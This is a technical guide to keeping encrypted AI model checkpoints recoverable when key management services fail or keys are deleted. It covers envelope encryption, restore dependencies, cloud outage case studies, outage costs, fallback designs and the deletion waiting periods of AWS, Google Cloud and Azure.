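# Keeping Encrypted Model Checkpoints Recoverable When Keys Are Lost, Unavailable or Deleted

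## What an encrypted checkpoint needs in order to be restored

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model in training. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and usually the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that works out the adjustments. When a large training run crashes, it can resume from a recent checkpoint instead of starting over. Developers also archive some checkpoints, keeping them for months or years after training ends to run the model, study it, or train a later model from it.

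Developers encrypt checkpoints because the weights are the part of an AI system most worth stealing. Anyone who has them can run the model without safeguards or monitoring, for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Encrypted files are unreadable without the key, so a thief who copies only the files cannot use the weights. For the same reason, a developer who cannot reach the key cannot restore the model from any replica or backup. AI developers have disclosed few such losses, so most of the evidence about this risk comes from cloud computing and from other organizations that depend on cryptographic keys.

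Suppose a training run for a model with 1 trillion parameters uses 10,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, at $3 an hour each. The cluster costs $30,000 an hour and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. For each parameter, the checkpoint holds 2 bytes for the weight, 4 bytes for a higher-precision master copy that the optimizer updates, and 8 bytes for the optimizer's moments (two running averages of past gradients). The checkpoint is therefore 14 terabytes (TB), including 2 TB of weights. Those 2 TB are enough to run the model, but resuming training properly also requires the optimizer state. Encrypting only the 2 TB would not keep the weights secret, because the master copy contains the same weights at higher precision.

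These figures are hypothetical but not outlandish. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a 2023 model. That sum would pay for about 108 days of the assumed cluster.

### Data keys and wrapping keys

Most organizations keep their important keys in a key management service (KMS), a networked service that holds keys and uses them on request. The KMS relies on hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, explains in the best-practices guide for its own KMS that keys cannot leave the service in plaintext and that a symmetric key encrypts less than 4 KB at a time. Encrypting a 14 TB checkpoint in pieces that small would take about 3.4 billion requests.

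Developers use two layers of keys, a method called envelope encryption. The training software obtains a symmetric data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the checkpoint with it locally. The key management service (KMS) then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a wrapping key that stays inside the service. The software stores the wrapped data key, usually beside the checkpoint, and discards the unencrypted copy.

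Decrypting the 14 TB now requires a 32-byte data key, and decrypting that key requires a wrapping key held in the key service. Neither a thief nor the developer can export the wrapping key, so the developer can have a backup copy only if they generated the key outside the service and imported it.

### What guidance on weight security covers

Published guidance on protecting weights recommends encryption almost everywhere but offers little advice on what to do if the keys are lost. Most of it still uses RAND's 2024 report as its reference point. The report defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND limited the report to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and left out availability because it considered it an important but separate issue.

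The encryption rules tighten with each security level (SL). SL1 requires at least 128-bit encryption. SL2 raises that to 256 bits and puts all keys in a key management system. SL3 moves weights and keys onto machines that run nothing less secure. At SL4, the key that encrypts the weights is created inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, and exists only there. SL5 adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids any other way to obtain a key, so if someone loses the key, "those data are lost forever".

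Few developers face that last rule yet. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk on datacenters and model weights that FAR.AI published, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

Other guidance also deals mostly with theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the security of weights as a matter of keeping attackers out through access control, hardened environments and encrypted processing. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a joint guide from government agencies, recommends encrypting weights at rest and keeping the keys in an HSM. The full list of controls for weights that RAND publishes with *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) goes further by including regular backups of the weights, but it has no entry for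 backing up the keys. An organization could apply both the encryption and backup controls and still be unable to read its backups if it lost the keys. The shorter table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the same guide, includes the encryption controls but omits the backups.

The closest thing to a rule about key loss is SC-12(1), a control in NIST's baseline for high-impact systems that requires an organization to keep information available when users lose cryptographic keys. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that turns RAND's top level into specifications, lists availability as an objective. Its own controls lean toward secrecy, with keys in hardware that the host computer cannot read and tamper responses that may erase sensitive data. But the draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue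 of security controls, and Thiergart and colleagues expect adopters to also apply most of an existing high-security baseline, such as the NIST one that contains SC-12(1). RAND's SL4 includes the control too, because it calls for the equivalent of FedRAMP High, a US standard for cloud services that builds on NIST's high-impact baseline.

A developer at RAND's SL5 would therefore need to have no way of recovering a lost key, yet lose no information when a key goes missing. It could meet both requirements by keeping two copies of the weights encrypted under unrelated keys, so that one copy stays readable if either key is lost. RAND forbids second routes to a key but not second copies of the weights, and even at SL4 it allows several protected setups that each hold a copy. The developer would have to guard the second copy too, and RAND does not discuss whether the protection against key loss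 justifies this.

Outsiders can learn little about safeguards against key loss from what developers publish. When Anthropic activated stricter protections in 2025, it said its security controls were aimed at the theft of weights. By October 2026, its published roadmap defined security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, and destroying a model's key would surely count as sabotage. But Anthropic redacts parts of the public version, so readers cannot tell from it how the company protects its keys against loss.

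### One restore, link by link

Suppose the assumed cluster crashes at night. The job restarts and has to load the newest checkpoint. Six things have to happen, in this order:

1. The job obtains an identity token. It proves what it is to an identity provider, which issues a short-lived credential. This takes a working identity provider, a network path to it, and clocks that roughly agree, because the token expires.
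2. The request passes the access policy. The KMS checks the token against the rules attached to the key and the rules attached to the account. If someone has renamed the job's role since the last restore, the check fails.
3. The job calls the KMS. It sends the wrapped data key to the right service, in the right account and region.
4. An HSM unwraps the data key. In the design that AWS describes, any HSM in a regional fleet can handle the request. The wrapping key sits in storage in encrypted form. The HSM fetches it, decrypts it in its own memory, performs the operation, and returns the encrypted form to storage. The job gets back a plain data key.
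5. The job reads the ciphertext. At an assumed 100 gigabytes a second, 14 TB takes 140 seconds. The job also needs the index that lists the pieces and their order. With AES-GCM, the usual encryption method, a single message cannot exceed about 64 gigabytes, so a checkpoint this size has at least 200 pieces and in practice often thousands.
6. The job decrypts and verifies. Each AES-GCM piece carries a tag, and a wrong key or one altered byte produces an error. The tags do not reveal that somebody has swapped in an older checkpoint with valid tags of its own. For that the developer needs a separate record of what the right files are, such as the hashes and digital signatures on RAND's list of controls.

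All six links have to work for the checkpoint to be restored. Copying the 14 TB to a second continent makes only the fifth link more reliable, so a copy of the files alone is not enough to recover the model.

Each link also adds to the chance that a restore fails. AWS commits to 99.999% availability for its KMS, which is one of the six links, and that allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If each of the other five is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain is available about 99.5% of the time, or down for about 44 hours a year. This figure is only a rough guide because real failures are not independent, and one network fault can break several links at once.

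### Delay, denial and destruction

For planning purposes, the useful thing to know about a failed restore is what would fix it.

Sometimes the key exists and the developer has permission to use it, but a service in the chain is down. The developer can restore the checkpoint once the service is back. In the running example, this delay costs up to $30,000 an hour in idle accelerators.

In a denial, the key exists and the services run, but something blocks access. For example, an administrator may have disabled the key, a policy change may have locked out the restore job, or a billing dispute may have frozen the cloud account. Waiting will not restore access. Someone with the authority to lift the block has to notice the problem, be reachable, and act. If nobody has that authority any more, denial can be as permanent as destruction, the third outcome.

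A key is destroyed when no copy of it remains anywhere. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try on any budget, so the data can't be recovered. Organizations sometimes destroy keys on purpose to erase data quickly, which is called crypto-shredding, but destroying a key by accident makes the data just as unrecoverable.

Error messages do not always show which of these has happened, and one can turn into another. For example, a key scheduled for deletion is denied to users during its waiting period but can still be recovered. Unless someone cancels the deletion, the key is destroyed when that period ends.

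Disaster planners set two targets that apply here. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable gap between a failure and a working system. The recovery point objective is the most work, measured in time, that the organization will accept losing. With a save every 30 minutes, a crash in the running example loses at most about half an hour of training, worth $15,000, but only if the newest checkpoint can be opened.

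Suppose one wrapping key covers the whole run and somebody destroys it on day 60. By then the run has saved 2,880 checkpoints, one every thirty minutes, and the developer can't read any of them. Saving every five minutes would not have helped, because the same key would have covered those checkpoints too. While the cluster is still running, the model's state is in the accelerators' memory, and the developer can save a new checkpoint under a new key. If the cluster crashes first, the developer has to restart from day zero and loses $43.2 million of computing.

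How strict each of the two targets needs to be also depends on the checkpoint. A live training run needs its newest checkpoint within minutes but can usually do without last week's. Restoring an archived checkpoint of a finished model can often wait for days, but the only way to replace it is to train the model again, so the developer should accept a slower restore but protect the checkpoint strongly against destruction.

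### Taking the inventory

A team can find out what a restore depends on by working backward from one checkpoint. They list each item the restore needs, then what each of those items needs, until they reach things that need nothing else, such as a person with a hardware token. It also helps to record who can delete each item.

| What the restore needs | What to record | If it is gone for good |
|---|---|---|
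| Encrypted pieces and their index | Locations, number of copies, hashes | Destruction of that checkpoint |
| Wrapped data key | Where it sits, and whether each copy of the files has one | Destruction, even with the wrapping key intact |
| Wrapping key, in the right version | Service, account, region, key identifier, version | Destruction of every checkpoint that depends on it |
| Identity provider and role | Role names, who can recreate them | Denial until someone rebuilds them |
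| Access policies | Who can use the key, who can change the rules | Denial until someone with authority rewrites them |
| Decryption software and settings | Library version, file format, any label bound to the key | Denial until engineers reconstruct them |
| Hashes and signature-checking keys | Where they sit, apart from the checkpoint | Files that open but that nobody can vouch for |

Wrapped data keys are the easiest item to miss. Some systems keep them in a database instead of beside the checkpoint files, and the team that backs up the files may not know that the database matters. Even if the database is backed up, a copy from last month has no entries for this month's checkpoints. Without its wrapped data key, a checkpoint is lost even if the wrapping key is safe in its HSM. A developer can prevent this by storing the wrapped data key with every copy of the files, since it takes up a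 few hundred bytes at most and is useless to anyone who cannot get the wrapping key.

A restore may also require a label. Some key management services, including AWS's, let the caller bind a label, such as the name of the training run, to a wrapped key. The service then unwraps the key only for a request that carries the identical label. If the label was stored only in a configuration file and someone has since deleted it, the restore fails even though every key is still available.

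Old key versions matter mainly for archives. Rotation adds new key material under the same name, but data encrypted before the rotation still needs the old material. A checkpoint left untouched for eighteen months under quarterly rotation may be six versions behind. Cloud services that rotate keys automatically generally keep the old versions and select the right one. A team that runs its own HSMs has to do this itself, and if it moves only the current version to new hardware, older data is left without the key version it needs. The team can avoid this by re-wrapping, which means unwrapping each data key with the old version and wrapping it with the new one, without changing the 14 TB of ciphertext.

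An ordinary AWS KMS key works only in its own region, so a copy of the files in another region still depends on KMS in the first. AWS also offers multi-Region keys, whose copies share the same key material but have independent access policies. A restore can therefore be denied in the second region even though the same job works in the first.

### Circular dependencies

Once the inventory is done, one can draw an arrow from each item to whatever it needs. If the arrows form no loops, there is at least one order in which everything can start from cold, and that order is the recovery plan. A loop rules out any such order, but it goes unnoticed in normal operation because every item in it is already running.

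Secrets stores are a common source of circular dependencies. A secrets store is a server that supplies passwords and credentials to other software, and it keeps its own contents encrypted. Many can call a cloud KMS at startup to unwrap the key to those contents (HashiCorp's Vault calls this auto-unseal). The store then needs the cloud key to start. If the only credentials for the cloud account are inside the store, nobody can reach that key until the store has started. This problem can go unnoticed for years, until a power failure interrupts both the store and access to the cloud key.

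A key backup can end up encrypted with the key it backs up. This happens when a backup tool encrypts everything it writes with the company's default key, and that key is among the ones in the backup. Routine checks don't reveal the problem, because the backup is recent and a test restore succeeds while the original key is still available. If the original key is lost, the backup can't be decrypted.

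Ordinary office systems can also create circular dependencies. The identity provider may control access to the wrapping key needed to unlock its own servers' disks. The recovery instructions may be in a wiki that staff can't open because single sign-on has failed.

A developer can find dependency loops by checking whether each item in the inventory would start if everything else on the list were switched off. To break a loop, the developer has to move one item out of it, for example by keeping an emergency cloud credential on a hardware token in a safe, with printed instructions next to it. That token is then worth stealing, so it needs its own protection and should give access to as little as possible.

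## Keeping a training run going when the key service is down

A training process that already holds a plain data key in memory can keep encrypting and decrypting with it while the KMS is down, as long as the process keeps running. AWS documents this behavior for encrypted disk volumes attached to its virtual machines. When a volume is attached, the KMS unwraps its data key once, and the host keeps the plain key in its own hardware for every later read and write. The disk therefore keeps working if the KMS goes down, but if someone detaches the volume, the host discards the key and the volume can't be attached again until the KMS is back.

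Training on the cluster in the running example continues through an outage too, so at first nobody may notice. At the next half-hourly save, software that requests a fresh data key for each checkpoint cannot get one, so it cannot write the checkpoint. If the job crashes, it cannot unwrap the key to the previous checkpoint either. A newly launched replacement machine may not start, because its disk needs a key from the KMS.

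A job that already holds its data key can still fail to save a checkpoint if the storage service adds a second layer of encryption that depends on the key service. According to AWS's *Request quotas*, Amazon S3 makes its own KMS request each time a customer uploads or downloads a KMS-encrypted object. Because the checkpoint is already encrypted when it leaves the cluster, the developer can set S3 to use its own keys for the second layer, which avoids calls to the customer's KMS key.

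### What failed in past outages

Most of the public evidence comes from cloud providers' reports on their own outages. In three of the best-documented recent outages, the reported fault was in a system around the key service.

On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated processes in Amazon's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other while updating DNS, the directory that turns service names into network addresses. They left an empty entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* does not mention the KMS, but the full list of affected services is published elsewhere, so the KMS may also have had errors. The service that issues short-lived identity tokens had errors during two periods of 88 minutes each. A restore job without a valid token could not have used the KMS even if the KMS was working.

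Machines that were already running stayed up, but launches of new ones were unreliable for 14 hours. This affected some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse. When the credentials on their clusters' machines expired, Redshift automatically tried to replace the machines, but the replacements could not launch. AWS finished restoring those clusters more than a day after the token service first recovered. A training cluster that automatically replaces any machine with expired credentials could get stuck in the same way.

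Azure had a longer identity failure on 3 February 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, customers in two US regions had trouble obtaining tokens for managed identities, which let software prove what it is without a stored password, from 00:08 to 06:05 UTC. Engineers had just repaired an earlier fault, which released a backlog of blocked work. Automatic retries multiplied the load until it overwhelmed the identity service in East US, and the routing system then sent the retries to West US, which was overwhelmed too. Microsoft added capacity twice, but this did not help, and it had to remove all the traffic and let it back in gradually. In its review, Microsoft reported no fault in Key Vault, Azure's key service.

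Every Google Cloud API request passes through Service Control, which checks authorization and quotas. On 12 June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control in every region. The ticketing company Ventrata reproduces Google's report on the outage in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Engineers turned off the faulty code within 40 minutes, but recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded their database. The report does not mention Cloud KMS, Google's key management service, but requests for keys go through the same checks, so Cloud KMS could have been unreachable even if it was working. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found that the failure also stopped Google's services from authenticating to one another.

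Key services sometimes fail. Google Cloud's *Service Health* records an incident in the us-east1 region on 18 July 2025 that lasted 1 hour and 58 minutes and affected Cloud KMS, Cloud HSM and Cloud External Key Manager. A notice copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, apparently about the same event, attributes it to a mistake during planned hardware maintenance. Another copied notice, *us multiregion* (2022), lists Cloud KMS as the only affected service during almost three hours of elevated errors.

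Azure's Key Vault intermittently failed to authenticate customers or return secrets during a power failure in West US on 7 and 8 February 2026. The whole event lasted more than 20 hours, but Microsoft does not say how long Key Vault was affected. A fault can also affect only one customer's vault. Hinton (2026) reported in *Azure Key Vault SecretGet returning HTTP 500 since March 25, 2026* that a vault was still returning errors about 20 hours after they began.

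Amazon's public record looks better. AWS has published summaries of 18 major events since 2011, and none has the KMS in its title. However, a copy of an AWS notice, *Increased Error Rates* (2026), lists the KMS among the services that a storage fault disrupted in one European region for about 80 minutes in March 2026. In such an outage, a job may lose access to both its files and its keys.

The longest case involved Elastic Cloud, which hosts search databases. On 5 September 2024, some of its AWS deployments that used customers' own keys became unavailable. Elastic's *AWS Deployments configured with BYOK are currently unavailable* (2024) shows almost 29 hours between the first notice and the last. Elastic wrote in its first notice that it had identified the cause, but never named it on the incident page. The fault could have been in the KMS, in permissions or in Elastic's own software. Elastic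 wrote that service returned once the affected customers had followed its solution, which sounds more like blocked access than a key service outage.

A regional outage does not always disrupt the key service. In October 2026, a power failure disrupted services in Google Cloud's London region for about six hours. Google Cloud lists 40 affected services, and Cloud KMS is not among them.

None of these reports mentions a training run that stalled because it couldn't get a key. They rarely describe what customers were running, so such a case could easily have gone unrecorded.

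### What an availability promise covers

Under a 99.999% availability commitment, a service can be down for about 26 seconds in a 30-day month. If every request had failed during Google's us-east1 incident, the downtime would have equaled nearly 23 years of that allowance.

AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* (2022) also limits the remedy for a breach to a credit against future KMS bills. The credit is 10% of the month's KMS charges in the region if availability was at least 99%, 25% if it was between 95% and 99%, and 100% if it was below 95%. A complete six-hour outage reduces the month's availability to about 99.2%, so a developer that spends $1,000 a month on KMS in that region would get a $100 credit.

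The AWS KMS agreement counts a request as failed only if it returns one of two server error codes. Throttled requests, which AWS rejects for exceeding a quota, normally return a different code and so do not count. Nor does the failure of a job that cannot get an identity token, because it never reaches the KMS. The agreement also excludes keys the customer has disabled and keys in custom key stores, which are HSM clusters or key managers that customers run.

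The KMS is also rarely the least reliable part of the restore process. If the other five dependencies are each available 99.9% of the time, as assumed earlier, together they account for about 3.6 hours of expected downtime a month, compared with 26 seconds for the KMS. A developer that wants more reliable restores should therefore usually start with identity, networking and storage.

### What a six-hour outage costs

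Suppose the cluster in the running example cannot use the KMS for six hours, about as long as Azure's identity failure, and cannot write a new checkpoint in that time. If the job keeps running, the developer loses nothing. If it crashes, the developer loses all the work since the last checkpoint, and the cluster sits idle until the outage ends. A later crash destroys more work but leaves less idle time, so the total loss is always the time from the last checkpoint to the end of the outage, which is 6 to 6.5 hours, or $180,000 to $195,000.

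A large cluster that fails at random times, once every 5 hours on average, has a 1 − e^(−6/5), or about 70%, chance of crashing at least once during a six-hour key service outage. The expected loss is about $131,000. In six hours without an outage, the same cluster would crash 1.2 times on average and lose about $9,000 of work, not counting restart time.

| Length of outage | Chance of a crash | Average cost if the job crashes | Expected cost |
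|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 26% | $52,500 | $14,000 |
| 3 hours | 45% | $97,500 | $44,000 |
| 6 hours | 70% | $187,500 | $131,000 |
| 29 hours | Over 99% | $877,500 | $875,000 |

For short outages, the expected training time lost grows faster than the length of the outage, because a longer outage makes a crash more likely and increases the time lost if one happens. Lengthening an outage from 1.5 hours to 6 multiplies the expected loss of training time by more than nine.

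The assumed failure rate agrees with the one Meta reported in 2024 for training Llama 3. That run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every 5 hours. A 2025 study of Meta's research clusters projected a higher rate, with a failure every 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs. That scales to about one every 3 hours for 10,000 GPUs and raises the chance of a crash in a six-hour outage to about 87%. Both figures come from older hardware than a new cluster would use in 2026, so a developer should substitute the rate from its own logs.

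### Restart surges and quotas

When the KMS comes back, thousands of workers may request keys at once. By default, AWS limits each account to 100,000 symmetric-key requests per second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, 20,000 in six other regions and 10,000 elsewhere. These limits are fairly generous, as AWS doubled them in July 2024 (AWS, 2024). Some worked examples in AWS's documentation still use older, lower figures, so it is safer to check the account's own quota.

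If each of the 10,000 workers reads ten pieces of the checkpoint, and each piece has its own data key, the restart needs 100,000 unwrapping requests. These take at least one second in Northern Virginia and ten seconds in most regions, so they would not delay a restart for long.

Retries cause more trouble. If all 10,000 workers retry ten times a second, they send 100,000 requests a second, ten times the limit in most regions, and may keep doing so until someone intervenes. According to Google's report, Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, the usual protection against this. With backoff, each worker waits a random time before retrying and doubles the maximum wait after each failure, up to a cap. With a one-minute cap, the average wait grows to 30 seconds, and the 10,000 workers together send about 330 requests a second.

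A restart also wipes the keys the workers had cached. Microsoft's *Azure status history* for September 2026 describes a similar effect in the Azure OpenAI Service. A routine deployment emptied one service's caches at a busy time, two defects made things worse, and traffic to the system behind the caches rose to about 20 times normal. Customers had intermittent failures for almost six hours.

Loading training data may use up the KMS request quota before restoring the checkpoint does. If the data is in S3 under KMS encryption, opening each file can require a KMS request, and 10,000 workers each opening 20 files a second would exceed even the largest default quota. AWS's best-practices guide notes that requests count against the quota of the account that makes them, even if another account owns the key. A developer can therefore avoid this competition by restoring checkpoints from a different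 account than the one that loads training data.

Google Cloud also has quotas, and its *Monitor and adjust Cloud KMS quotas* says that a request over quota can fail with a "RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED" error. Customers can opt in to automatic quota adjustments. Software should send requests more slowly when it gets this error, which does not mean that the key is missing.

A better design has one worker unwrap the data key and send it to the others over the cluster's internal network, so the restart needs one request per key instead of one from every worker. The connection must be authenticated and encrypted because it carries the plain key. The same network already carries the weights during training, so sending the key over it adds little risk.

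### Remedies and what they expose

Backoff and fewer requests help the job recover after an outage. To save a checkpoint or restart during an outage, the job needs another way to get a usable key or a copy of the training state.

| Remedy | Can the job save to storage? | Can it restart? | What it gives a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one data key for many checkpoints | Yes | Yes, if a copy of the key survives the crash | One key that opens all of those checkpoints |
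| Fetch data keys ahead | Yes, until they run out | Yes, if the newest used key survives | Keys to checkpoints the job has not written yet |
| Keep replicas in other machines' memory | No | Yes, if enough machines stay up | More copies of the weights inside the cluster |
| Wrap each data key in two regions | Yes, if one region works | Yes, if one region works | Two key services to attack, either of which is enough |
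| Wrap a locally made data key under a public key | Yes | Only if the private key is within reach | Little, if the private key stays in an HSM |
| Spread out retries | No | Only after the outage | Nothing |

The simplest change is to use each data key for longer. If the job keeps one for a day, that key covers 48 checkpoints, and a thief who reads it from memory can open all of them. This adds less risk than it might seem, because someone who can read the training machines' memory can usually take the current weights directly. Sharing the key with other runs or with archived checkpoints would be worse. With randomly chosen starting values, the usual limit for AES-GCM is about 4 billion encrypted pieces per key. At 5,000 pieces per checkpoint, a day of saves uses 240,000.

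The larger drawback is slower revocation. If the developer suspects a break-in and disables the wrapping key, a process that already has the plaintext data key can keep using it. Revocation may therefore take as long as the maximum time that software is allowed to hold a key.

Fetching keys ahead lets each checkpoint have its own data key. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a six-hour reserve needs 12 keys and a full day needs 48. The job can discard keys after use, which protects older checkpoints better than a single daily key does. It still has to keep the newest used key, because without it the job could keep saving checkpoints during the outage but couldn't restart from them.

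That newest key also has to survive the crash. A restart usually clears the workers' memory, so a small separate program on several machines should hold the key and pass it to the restarted workers. While the KMS is unreachable, this program controls who gets the key, so it needs a way to verify workers without the identity provider, such as certificates issued in advance.

Longer-lived identity tokens would help with outages like Azure's. If a token lasts 12 hours and the job renews it every 6, the current token always has at least 6 hours left. A thief who copies the token may be able to use it for up to 12 hours, so the developer should restrict its use to the training machines and the few operations they need.

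A training run can recover from a machine failure without any keys if each machine keeps a copy of another machine's share of the training state in its ordinary memory. The replacement machine then loads the copy over the cluster's network. GEMINI, a system from researchers at Rice University and Amazon, used this approach in 2023 to speed up recovery. With eight accelerators per machine, the running example has 1,250 machines, and one full set of copies takes about 11 GB on each. The copies need the same protection as the originals, but every machine that holds one already handles part of the model.

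This works well when one machine fails, but not if the whole cluster loses power or the scheduler clears every machine's memory before restarting the job. The replacement machine must also already be running, with its disk unlocked. New launches were unreliable for 14 hours in AWS's October 2025 outage, and a copied notice in Pingoru's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* shows another 77 minutes of launch errors in September 2026. If each failure disables one machine, three running spares are enough for about 97% of six-hour outages. They cost $72 an hour at the assumed price and also shorten ordinary restarts.

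If each data key is wrapped under keys in two regions, the job can use the second region's KMS when the first is down. The software should save the checkpoint as soon as one region has wrapped the key and add the other wrapped copy later. Requiring both copies before saving is less reliable than using a single region, because an outage in either region stops every save.

A second region helps less if both regions depend on the same services. AWS designs KMS so that a problem in one region cannot affect another, but identity services are not always isolated this way. During the October 2025 outage, Redshift customers in every region temporarily could not run queries with one type of credential, because Redshift was calling an identity service in Northern Virginia. Google's June 2025 fault reached every region almost at once. Azure's retries show that a sudden failover can also bring down the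 second region, so workers should move to it gradually.

The job can also save without contacting the KMS by generating a data key locally and wrapping it under a public key that it downloaded earlier. The matching private key stays in an HSM, so a thief on the cluster cannot use the public key to unwrap anything. The job can also restart during the outage if that HSM is on the developer's own site, but not if it belongs to the KMS that is down. The data key should be temporary, and the developer should wrap it under the normal wrapping key once the KMS returns. Common public-key methods such as RSA are vulnerable to future quantum computers, so someone who copied the files and the wrapped key during the outage might be able to open them years later. Storing the local key in a file next to the checkpoint would be quicker, but anyone who copied both could read the weights immediately.

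Software needs a strict rule for when to use these fallbacks. A timeout or a server error suggests an outage. A reply that the key is disabled or access is denied may mean someone blocked it on purpose, and a fallback would then override that decision. An attacker might also cause an outage to push the job into a less protected mode, so each use of a fallback should alert the security team.

The rule must also set how long to wait. In late September 2026, some Azure network gateways could not fetch their configuration from a central service. Microsoft reports that they switched to a locally stored copy after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, which restored their connections. In the running example, a 30-minute wait would cost $15,000 for a crashed job. A job that is still training can wait at no cost, as long as it switches before the next checkpoint is due.

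For this cluster, a reasonable starting point is to fetch a day's worth of data keys ahead, keep the most recently used key on several machines, and maintain replicas with a few running spares. The job could then save and restart through any of the outages above that left the cluster and its storage running, except perhaps the last few hours of Elastic's. However, revoking access to the keys could take up to a day. A developer that finds this too slow can hold six hours of keys instead, but then a longer outage will stop its saves.

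### External key managers

Some developers keep their wrapping keys in an external key manager, a system outside the cloud provider's control. The cloud KMS forwards each request to it. The developer can then cut off the provider's access to the keys, but every save and restore depends on the cloud KMS, the external manager and the network between them.

An external key manager adds a second point of failure because requests still go through the cloud KMS. Google's us-east1 incident affected Cloud External Key Manager for the same 1 hour and 58 minutes as Cloud KMS, so storing keys elsewhere did not help customers whose requests went through that region. An external manager that is available 99.9% of the time adds about 43 minutes of expected downtime a month, which AWS does not count toward its availability commitment.

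External managers also handle fewer requests. AWS sets a default limit of 1,800 requests a second for each external key store, and several accounts may share that limit. The 100,000 requests in the restart example would take at least 56 seconds, versus one second with ordinary keys in Northern Virginia. AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether customers can raise the limit, so a developer should ask AWS before relying on a higher one. The external manager's own hardware may handle fewer requests than AWS's limit allows.

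A developer that needs an external key manager should run at least two copies of it at separate sites, with separate network connections to the cloud. The developer also has more reason to let the training machines hold data keys for longer, although the machines can then keep using those keys for some time after the developer cuts off access to the wrapping key.

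## How key deletion works and how to set its waiting period

When someone starts deleting a wrapping key in one of the large cloud services, requests to use the key begin to fail almost at once. The resulting restore failures can look like an outage, but the provider won't repair them, and the deletion becomes permanent unless someone cancels it during the waiting period.

### From enabled to destroyed

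| State | Can the key unwrap data keys? | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Yes | Not applicable |
| Disabled | No | Anyone with permission to enable the key |
| Awaiting deletion | No | Anyone with permission to cancel, until the period ends |
| Destroyed | No | Nobody, except that Google Cloud lets an owner re-import imported key material |

AWS calls the third state "pending deletion", Google calls it "scheduled for destruction" and Microsoft calls it "soft-deleted". Google Cloud's *Key version states* says that a key version restored from this state is disabled. A restored key on AWS is also disabled. Recovery therefore takes two steps, cancelling the deletion and then enabling the key, and each needs its own permission. AWS won't enable a key until someone has cancelled its deletion.

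A deletion request on AWS covers the whole key, including every version of its key material. Google Cloud destroys one version at a time, so someone tidying up after a rotation can destroy an old version while the current one keeps working. In *Problems with auto unseal via Google KMS*, an undated forum thread, a user describes a Vault secrets store that kept running after the key version it depended on was destroyed, and failed only when a maintenance restart required it to unwrap its own key again. Google support told the user it could not restore a version destroyed more than 24 hours earlier.

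A training run can take just as long to reveal a pending deletion. If it fetches a day's worth of data keys ahead, it may not contact the KMS until a day after the deletion request. If it then treats the error as an outage and switches to a wrapping key in another region, saves could keep succeeding throughout the waiting period. This is another reason to switch keys only after timeouts and server errors.

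This risk is worse with public-key wrapping. AWS warns that anyone with a downloaded public key can keep encrypting with it after the private key is deleted, with no error or warning. A training job that wraps its data keys this way during an outage could keep writing checkpoints that nobody can decrypt. The developer can catch this by regularly trying to unwrap one of those data keys.

### How the providers' waiting periods differ

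| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault and Managed HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default period | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Allowed range | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days (from zero for import-only keys) | 7 to 90 days |
| Who sets it | Whoever requests the deletion | Whoever creates the key | Whoever creates the vault or HSM |
| Can the developer change it later? | Yes, with each request | No | No |
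| Can someone cut it short? | Only by cancelling and choosing a shorter one | No | Yes, unless purge protection is on |

On AWS, the person who schedules a key's deletion also chooses the waiting period, so someone who deletes a key by mistake decides how long others have to notice. The actual period may be up to 24 hours longer than the one chosen, but developers shouldn't rely on the extra time. On Google Cloud and Azure, the person deleting the key can't shorten the period, but the developer can't lengthen it either if the key turns out to protect something valuable. The developer can instead create a new key or vault with a longer period and re-wrap the data keys under it.

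Older Google keys need checking because their waiting period may be only 24 hours. That used to be Google's default, and the period is fixed when a key is created. Comments in the sample code in Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* still give the old figure.

Azure's default waiting period is 90 days, but a user with the right permission can destroy a deleted key sooner. Microsoft describes deletion as two operations. A user first deletes the key, and a user with a separate permission can then "purge" it, which destroys it immediately. Purge protection blocks purging until the waiting period ends, but it is optional and off by default. Once it is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it or turn it off, according to the company's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. Without it, a person or script with both permissions can destroy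 a key within minutes, so a developer should turn it on for any vault that holds wrapping keys for checkpoints.

Cost can be a reason to choose a shorter waiting period. Microsoft's *Managed HSM soft-delete overview* notes that a deleted Managed HSM, a set of HSMs reserved for one customer, is billed at its full hourly rate until Azure purges it. With purge protection on and the default period, a test HSM created by mistake is billed for 90 days after deletion. Teams can limit this charge by choosing a seven-day period for test HSMs, as long as they keep production keys out of them.

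#### Google's 45 days of leftover key material

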